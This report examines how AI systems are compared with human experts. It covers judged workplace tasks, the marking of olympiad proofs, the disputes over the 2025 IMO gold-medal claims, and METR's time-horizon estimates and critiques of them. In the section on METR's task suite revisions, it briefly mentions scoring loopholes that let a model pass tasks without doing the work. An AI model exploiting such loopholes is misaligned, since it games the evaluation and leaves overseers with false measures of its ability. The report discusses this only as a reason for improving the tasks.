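The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multiplier varies enormously between them. It also leaves out uncertainty about the human level, because the calculation treats the best human attempt on each task as fixed. A different two or three experts might have set a quite different level on a given task.

The experts may also have needed practice. A monitoring program rejected proposals that were too vague for the coding system to carry out, and the share of the experts' proposals it rejected was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, so they probably affected the experts' results less than this drop suggests, but people who had done the exercise before might still have performed better.

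### Experts as judges

Legal memos and sales presentations may have no score, so GDPval relies on professional judgement. OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations turn real work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished piece of work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human work with a model's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three judges assessed each attempt.

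In October 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the judges rated as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. "Human level" on this measure means tying with one professional per task, so it is closer to average professional performance than to the best individual's. But that professional had an advantage because they had helped define what the task required.

Two judges agreed 71% of the time, so a good part of any single verdict is taste or error. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new judges to review cases GPT-5 had lost, the judges rated its work better in 23% of their verdicts. They rated it bad in another 29%, including about 3% in which they rated it catastrophic, meaning that it would do real harm if used. A win rate counts a catastrophic failure and a slightly clumsy paragraph as the same loss. The judges may also have recognised some of the models, because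 Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Expert opinion can serve as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and scored them by their agreement with experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%, which is a more sensible target than 100%. That figure depends on the study's design, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only high-confidence judgements. Human agreement would be lower on more contested pairs.

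Published studies often give too little detail for readers to assess the human judgements they report. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed language-technology papers in which people judged long texts written by AI. Of these papers, 23% did not give the number of judges, and only 9% reported any statistical measures. None had calculated in advance how many judgements it needed to detect a difference.

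### The cost of expert time

Good baselines are rare partly because experts are expensive. If a benchmark has 50 tasks that take an expert 32 hours each, and two experts attempt every task, the baseline needs 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours. That is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts' time, those hours would cost about $380,000, not including recruitment or computing.

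Failed attempts add to the time and money needed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons by timing people on tasks, and it averages only the successful attempts, as ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If half the attempts failed and took as long as the successful ones, getting two successful times per task would require 6,400 hours and about $760,000. Two people per task would still give only a rough idea of how much experts differ.

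TasteVal's 24 human attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total, while a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. A team can reuse the human baseline for later models, whereas GDPval's judges must make 1,980 new comparisons for each model, nine on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. To save time, OpenAI trained an AI judge, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which they agreed with one another, but OpenAI still recommends human judges.

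Cost also affects whether a comparison is fair, because a developer could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the price of one TasteVal expert. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and AI at equal budgets. It plots performance against spending for each to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become the better value. In METR's example, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

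### Should the experts use AI?

Studies differ in how much AI help they allow human experts. Epoch AI's mathematicians worked without AI, while the experts on RE-Bench could use language models. TasteVal's experts had an AI to write code but had to do the thinking themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, participants could use AI tools to look things up as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. That last rule makes a "human" score hard to interpret, because one participant may have used a chatbot to check a date and another may have copied most of an answer.

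The main argument for letting experts use AI during the test is that they use it at work. A company deciding whether to replace its analysts with an AI system wants to know if the system outperforms analysts who are using their usual software, which now includes AI. A ban is also hard to enforce when experts take the test at home.

Some researchers want to test people and AI as a team. Haupt and Brynjolfsson called for such "centaur evaluations" in 2025 (cited in *UpBench*, 2025). *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulty of testing it that way. The Decoder similarly criticized METR's study of equal budgets for measuring AI working alone, although researchers normally use it as a tool. METR had sketched a curve for people working with AI, but it was hypothetical.

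GDPval shows how much the answer can change. The average task took a professional 404 minutes by the professionals' own estimates. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast. But suppose a professional asks GPT-5 for a draft, spends 109 minutes reviewing it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If *w* is the share of drafts that are good enough, the expected time is

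4.5 + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes.

At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the task takes 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. GPT-4o's drafts won 12.5% of the time, and using them would have slowed people down. Even a perfect model would make people only about 3.6 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes checking each draft.

A baseline of experts who use AI changes whenever the AI does. A model may beat experts who used last year's chatbot, while a better successor only ties with experts who used this year's. The comparison can also become circular, because an expert who accepts every suggestion from the model under test will match its score exactly, regardless of the expert's own ability. Testing whether AI has reached human skill in chemistry therefore requires a baseline of chemists who work without it.

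The two baselines measure different things, so the best design includes both, along with the AI alone, on the same tasks. *CentaurEval* (2025) did this with programming tasks in three professional tracks. People working without AI completed 19% of the tasks on average, AI alone completed less than 1%, and the two together completed 31%. The first two figures alone would not have shown that AI could help people with these tasks. However, the tasks were designed so that AI alone would fail, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary programming. If a stronger model did well enough alone, a person working with it might add nothing or even lower the score.

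## How olympiad problems are chosen, rated and marked

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, gives AI researchers new problems and a human baseline, both of which are otherwise expensive to get. A model released before the contest can't have memorised the six problems, and hundreds of the world's best young mathematicians attempt them under the same rules. The 2026 contest had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI's human baseline for FrontierMath came from about forty people.

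### From proposals to a paper

Countries propose problems months before the contest. A committee in the host country cuts the proposals to a shortlist of about thirty, covering algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). The leaders of the national teams then meet as a jury and vote to choose the six problems for the exam.

Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. The jury tries to make problems 1 and 4 the easiest, 2 and 5 medium, and 3 and 6 the hardest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that most high-school students could not solve even the easy ones, while professional mathematicians sometimes struggle with problems 3 and 6.

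This order is a prediction, and the jury can get it wrong. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem 3 within 4.5 hours. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (2025) reports that he wrote a full solution to the 2025 problem 3, which he was about to help mark, within an hour of waking. In 2026, problem 2 was supposedly medium but turned out to be hard. The six US contestants, who came second as a team, lost 14 of their 42 possible marks on it and only 12 on problem 6 (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026).

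### Marks and medals

Every problem requires a proof, which earns a whole number of marks from 0 to 7. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one mark. The organisers call the marking "coordination", and Chen took part in both 2024 and 2025.

The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves. Before they see any contestant's work, they must also write a marking scheme that sets the marks for each kind of partial progress. After the exam, the coordinators and each team's leader read the team's scripts separately, then meet to agree on the marks. The leader argues for the student and translates where necessary, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. If they can't agree, the case can go to the jury, but Chen says nobody had to consider this in 2024.

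Partial credit is scarce. In problem 5 of 2024, contestants had to find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid of hidden monsters. The marking scheme had 11 items, but only two mattered for almost all scripts, and each was worth one mark. Most contestants scored 0, 1 or 7. The scheme for problem 3 in 2025 was so strict that Chen several times called over the coordinator in charge of the problem to assure a team leader that it was meant to be applied as written. Chen also wishes the scheme had covered some mistakes that came up, such as a small, fixable slip that made the final answer too low.

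About half of the contestants win a medal, with gold for roughly the top 8%, silver for the next 16% and bronze for the next 24%. The jury sets the cutoffs after the marking, so they depend on how hard that year's contestants found the paper. Gold required 35 points out of 42 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. A score of 29, equal to four complete solutions plus one mark, would have earned silver in 2025. Because the standard for "gold-medal level" changes from year to year, a model's score is more informative when reported with the problems it solved.

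### Ratings of difficulty

Chen also maintains the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), in which he rates individual olympiad problems from 5 to 50 in steps of five. The ratings are his own judgement, though Epoch AI considers them as close as anyone has come to an authoritative expert opinion. Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, uses a coarser scale from 1 to 10 that also covers much easier competitions. The company's ratings apply to contests and positions within them, such as "average problem 3 or 6 at the IMO", rather than to each year's problems.

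Epoch AI combined the two scales. The other problems come from two US contests. The AIME has 15 questions with numerical answers, and the USAMO is a national olympiad in the same format as the IMO.

AIME questions range in difficulty from 2 for the first three to 6 for the last two. An olympiad problem gets a 7 if its MOHS rating is 15 or less, an 8 if 20 to 35, and a 9 if 40 or more.

The combined scale lets researchers track models from easy contests to hard ones, but it separates the hardest problems less finely. Problems 2 and 3 of 2025 and the 2024 snail problem are each rated 8 on this scale. Google's contest model solved the two 2025 problems, and Epoch AI suggested that AI may have nearly saturated this level. But when Epoch AI gave the snail problem to the somewhat weaker public version of the model, it failed all ten times.

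Contestants' average score on a problem is a measure of its difficulty that doesn't depend on any one expert's opinion. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that on problem 6 of 2025, 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks, 10 got between two and five, 45 got one and the rest got nothing. The average was therefore about 0.2 out of 7. But contestants know that the last problem of each day is usually the hardest, and many may sensibly spend their time on the others, so a low average can partly reflect the problem's position on the paper. An average can also hide how widely scores varied. On the 2024 snail problem, about a third of contestants got full marks and most of the others got little, so hardly anyone scored near the average.

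### AI results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three others by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The four complete solutions were worth 28 points, a silver-medal score. The conditions differed greatly from the contest's. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, according to a DeepMind statement quoted in Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

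AlphaProof failed on the snail problem but solved problem 6, which almost no contestant managed. Epoch AI found the solution unenlightening because it applied the given condition over and over in a long case-by-case analysis that no person would want to write.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs. Each scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Five contestants had perfect scores.

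In 2026, several AI systems got the full 42 marks, which only seven of the 666 contestants did. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce this result, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of a family of three (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four got full marks.

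According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model wrote four separate solutions to each problem, without tools, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

### The dispute over the 2025 scores

The 2025 results drew complaints about how the companies had run, marked and announced their tests. The results mattered a lot because a gold medal was a well-known milestone, and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a bet about it.

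OpenAI announced its score first. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei says that the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score. OpenAI's Noam Brown added that the company had declined the IMO's invitation to a version of the contest in Lean, and that the IMO had never offered it a version in ordinary language.

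Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday to announce its results. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" them. The newspaper Dawn (2025) quotes a statement, released by Google, in which the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions clear and precise. Google's model also used no tools and finished within the time limit. But Google had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general advice on approaching the IMO, and the model could explore several solutions in parallel.

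In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), who helped set and mark the problems, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The grader considers asking a few coordinators to check some proofs very different from a process that all the officials have endorsed. The grader also says that company employees with laptops approached markers at a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

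The president's confirmation is good evidence that Google's score was right, but it does not address the grader's complaint about the process, because in coordination a team leader argues for the script and the coordinators compare it with hundreds of others. OpenAI's score had no official confirmation.

In a broader objection, the mathematician Terence Tao asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the students work together, and submits only their best solution. Students who would not normally win bronze might then win gold. Tao therefore declined to comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the contest. The 2025 systems kept to the time limit and read the official questions, so some of these changes to the conditions don't apply to them. Others are harder to rule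 out, because a time limit restricts a person much more than it restricts a system that can follow many lines of reasoning at once.

People also disputed when companies should have announced their results, though this does not affect whether the scores were correct. Hassabis said the IMO's board had originally asked companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Brown said a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. According to sragavan99, one company announced its results within an hour of the students getting their medals.

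The official marking scheme could affect the two companies' scores. The IMO doesn't publish it, so outside markers have to devise their own. This hardly matters for a flawless proof, which would earn 7 marks under any sensible scheme. For a proof with a gap, two markers might agree on what is missing and still disagree about whether to deduct one mark or six. The 2025 cutoff for gold was exactly 35, so losing a single mark on any of the five proofs would have dropped either company to silver. Both companies published their proofs, and Epoch AI found no logical gaps in them, which makes a wrong score unlikely.

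The organisers had clearer arrangements in 2026. They gave companies the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and set a deadline for submissions. Xiaohongshu says that the rules banned human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the organisers for marking.

### How well different markers agree

Coordination and OpenAI's panel both end with an agreed mark, which doesn't show how far apart the markers were before they talked. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) keeps its markers separate. It tests models on new contests within days of the contests' release, mainly to avoid contamination. It found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 AIME would predict, even after allowing for how people did in the two years.

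Proofs are much harder than final answers to get right and to mark. For the IMO, expert markers write a scheme meant to resemble the official one. Two judges then mark each anonymous solution independently and justify their decisions, and the published score is the average of their marks. The best model on the 2025 problems was GPT-5, which came out shortly after the contest and scored 16 out of 42. It scored 95% on the AIME, where only the final answer counts.

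*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI can mark answers to olympiad-style problems. It introduced IMO-Bench, three benchmarks that Google used to develop its contest model. One contains 400 problems with short answers. An automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human experts on 791 of 800 answers (98.9%).

Another contains 60 problems that require proofs, half of them basic and half advanced. For these, the automatic grader also received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Luong and colleagues compared the average scores it gave 14 public models with the average scores human experts gave them. The correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step, was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was lower,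 at 0.87.

The results for individual proofs were much worse. The third benchmark has 1,000 proofs, and the AI grader must classify each as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same category as the human expert 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The smallest average error of any model was 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 marks out of 7.

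This task was harder because the graders had no reference solution or guidelines, but averaging also explains much of the difference. Suppose that an automatic grader's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 marks per proof. Over 30 problems, the typical error in the average is only 2/√30, or about 0.4 marks per problem, so the grader can rank models quite well. On a six-problem IMO paper, the typical error in the total is 2 × √6, or about 5 marks, which could easily change the colour of a medal. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias, since a grader that gave every proof one mark too many could still have a correlation of 1.

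Luong and colleagues found that the automatic grader sometimes missed serious logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs for being unusual. They recommend that people check its marks, and used human marks for their own main results.

Anthropic reduced the risk of lenient marking by counting a proof as correct only if all three AI judges accepted it. But two of the three were Anthropic's own models and might overlook the same errors as Opus 5. The human experts' marks are enough to support the score of 42, but they are a weak check on the AI panel. Even if 39% of the proofs the panel accepted were flawed, there would be a 5% chance that six picked at random were all sound.

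### One score from several attempts

There are several ways to score repeated attempts, some much more generous than others. Reporting only a model's best attempt raises its score in the same way that pooling several experts' answers raises theirs. A model that proves a result 30% of the time has a 76% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but a marker has to pick out the correct proof.

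In MathArena's IMO test, the model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and then judged them itself in a knockout tournament, picking the better of two proofs in each match until only one remained. Balunovic and colleagues marked only the winner, and repeated the procedure four times to get an average score. One judge who looked at some of the discarded proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

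A tournament can improve a score a great deal even if the model is a mediocre judge. Let *x* be the share of proofs that are correct at the start of a round, and let *r* be the chance that the model picks the correct proof when only one of the two is correct. After the round, the share of correct proofs is

*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*r*.

If the model picks at random (*r* = 0.5), the share of correct proofs stays the same. If *r* is 0.8 and the share starts at 5%, it rises to 8%, 12%, 19%, 28% and 40% over the five rounds. GPT-5's actual score was 38%.

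This kind of selection is legitimate, since contestants also throw away bad drafts and hand in one solution. But the score then reflects both the model and an expensive selection procedure. GPT-5's 24 final answers cost about $200, and a user who asked the model once would have got much worse proofs.

Anthropic counted all four solutions to each problem instead of choosing the best, so its result is evidence of how reliably Opus 5 could solve them. If the model had had an 88% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have had about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. Assuming the panel marked correctly, the model was probably more reliable than that on this paper.

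Companies can also choose which results to announce. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI suspected that Google might publish its score only if it was impressive. The IMO publishes every contestant's marks, so comparing announced AI scores with contestants' scores favours the AI systems.

### Did the 2025 gold medals show anything new?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI systems' gold medals were weak evidence of progress because the exam happened to have an unhelpful mix of difficulties. Five of the problems had MOHS ratings of 25 or less, and in May Google's Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. The hardest problem AlphaProof had solved, in 2024, was rated 40. A model that could solve problems rated up to 25 and one that could solve problems rated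 up to 45 would therefore both have scored 35 points. Epoch AI considered reliability the real achievement, since each system had only one submission and made no mistakes on five problems.

The argument about the gap is sound. The claim that the first five problems were within reach of earlier models is weaker, because it relies on ratings of how hard the problems are for people. The table compares these ratings with the average marks in MathArena's test of two public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest.

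| 2025 problem | MOHS rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | The two gold systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Gemini did best on problem 3, which has the highest rating of the first five, and poorly on problem 1, which has the lowest. Epoch AI acknowledges that no public model solved problem 1, and suggests that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes it easy for people. On problem 2, Gemini scored nothing in four tries, even though it chose each answer from 32 drafts, so getting full marks there takes more than making an existing skill reliable.

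Epoch AI could reply that the ability was already there and only needed better use. It mentions a professor who reported getting a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro without any further training, just by organising how the model worked through each problem. IMO-Bench offers a way to test this. Its advanced proof problems include a reworded version of the 2024 IMO, the 2025 USAMO and three complete papers of new problems. Converted into points out of 42, the human experts' marks were:

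| System | 2024 IMO, reworded | 2025 USAMO | New papers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's gold-medal model | 32 | 29 | 25.7 |
| Public Deep Think | 17 | 22 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the professor's method | 8 | 22 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 14 | 6.7 |

On the new papers, the professor's method added less than one point to Gemini's score, while the gold-medal model scored almost four times as high as plain Gemini. That is strong evidence of a real advance in writing proofs. Google built both the benchmark and the model, and used the benchmark to develop the model, so the score may somewhat overstate the model's ability. But the lead is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

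The same figures support Epoch AI's view of the contest. The gold-medal model averaged about 26 points on the new papers, well below the 35 it scored at the IMO and below the gold cutoffs for both 2025 and 2026. The 2025 paper suited it unusually well. Epoch AI had also said the new models might have abilities the contest could not reveal, and they did.

The 2026 results don't fully close the gap that the 2025 paper left between ratings of 25 and 50. Several systems solved every problem, including problem 6, but four of the six US contestants also got full marks on that problem. In 2025, only six people in the whole contest got full marks on problem 6. The 2026 problem was probably much easier, so a perfect score in 2026 did not by itself show that AI could solve a problem as hard as the 2025 one.

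## Measuring difficulty by the time a human expert needs

Chen's ratings rank olympiad problems by difficulty, but nobody could use them to compare writing a geometry proof with fixing a bug. METR rates a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which puts very different tasks on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, so it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes.

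Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains in a note for METR (2026) that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace. He adds that models usually finish a task much faster than people do, so a 50-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model could work alone for 50 minutes.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 automatically scored tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 are programming, machine-learning and security tasks from HCAST, which take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are research tasks from RE-Bench, which take about eight hours each. For example, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person a minute, writing a script to convert data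 between formats takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who knew the field but had no inside knowledge of the task. They covered most of the tasks, making more than 800 attempts over a total of 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

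METR excludes experts' failed attempts at a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is about 2.3. If no attempt succeeded, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the second version of METR's task suite used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks.

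Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are variants of one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

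*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The task length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% success rate, this length is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks take 16 times as long and the odds are 16 times lower, so *β* is 1 and each doubling of length halves the odds. The odds are 2 to 1 at one hour and even at two hours. This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so METR searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

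The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope *β*. If *β* were 0.5, a model with the same two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 7.5 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

METR can't measure much higher levels of reliability this way. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. That standard is hard to meet, given how many faulty problems turned up in FrontierMath.

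### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues measured the horizons of 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and plotted them on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The points lay close to a straight line, with horizons doubling about every seven months. This trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon because the line would have the same slope even if every horizon were ten times too long. In that case, models would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than the line indicates, or just under two years at that pace.

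In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four kinds of trend to a later version of METR's data. All four fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

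| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models, so the doubling time since 2019 had little room to change. But the new tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. On the new suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

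The two versions also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Their broad agreement therefore supports the trend less strongly than it appears to.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

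Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the interval is so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite had few of those left for Opus 4.6.

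METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. If a draw omits several of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the horizon rises sharply. The upper limit is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower limit. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the upper limit is well beyond the length of any task METR had tested.

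Choices about the curve also matter more at this point. In another note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point further out. Removing those failures let the curve fall more steeply.

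When Barry also left out the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on the public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Most of Barry's alternative methods lowered the estimate, but the results generally stayed within the published interval. Barry regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

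### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that models are rapidly improving at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some that call for judgement.

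On version 1.1, horizons had doubled roughly every four months since 2023. At that pace, the best horizon would have grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 57 hours after nine more months, well beyond the longest task in the old suite. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, it would have reached about 25 hours. If horizons on the new tasks are lower than these figures, the earlier estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time. Combining estimates from the two suites into one trend could therefore make a change of tasks look like a change in the pace of progress.

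### Does each doubling of human time add the same difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's public data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together, based on which items each test taker got right. They could then compare each task's estimated difficulty, which depended largely on which AI systems had solved it, with the time it took people.

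They then replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve whose slope could vary. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was on average barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

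A more flexible curve always fits the data used to build it better, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested their method on tasks it had not seen. They set aside about a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the families they had set aside. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same.

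The flat stretch may also explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed its tasks. Where difficulty hardly varies with task length, a small change in a model's pass rate can shift its horizon a lot.

Despite this finding, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of the models' ability directly and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's points therefore track ability well, even where the minutes on the axis are misleading. But nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take people weeks. If there is, a model's horizon could jump with little real improvement in its ability.

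The same data help explain what a 50% chance of success means. If success depended only on a task's length and each attempt were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. The real figure was 83%. So a model with a two-hour horizon can do some two-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance at each one. A task's length isn't enough to predict which tasks the model can do.

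### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation uses each task's human time as if it were exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could plausibly take anywhere from two to 32 hours.

These errors don't simply cancel out. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated the time they need, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest, and the best models' horizons are probably too high. Barry's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

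Leaving out failed human attempts creates a bias in the other direction. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, that is evidence that it takes more than ten hours. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, horizons rose by 28–47%.

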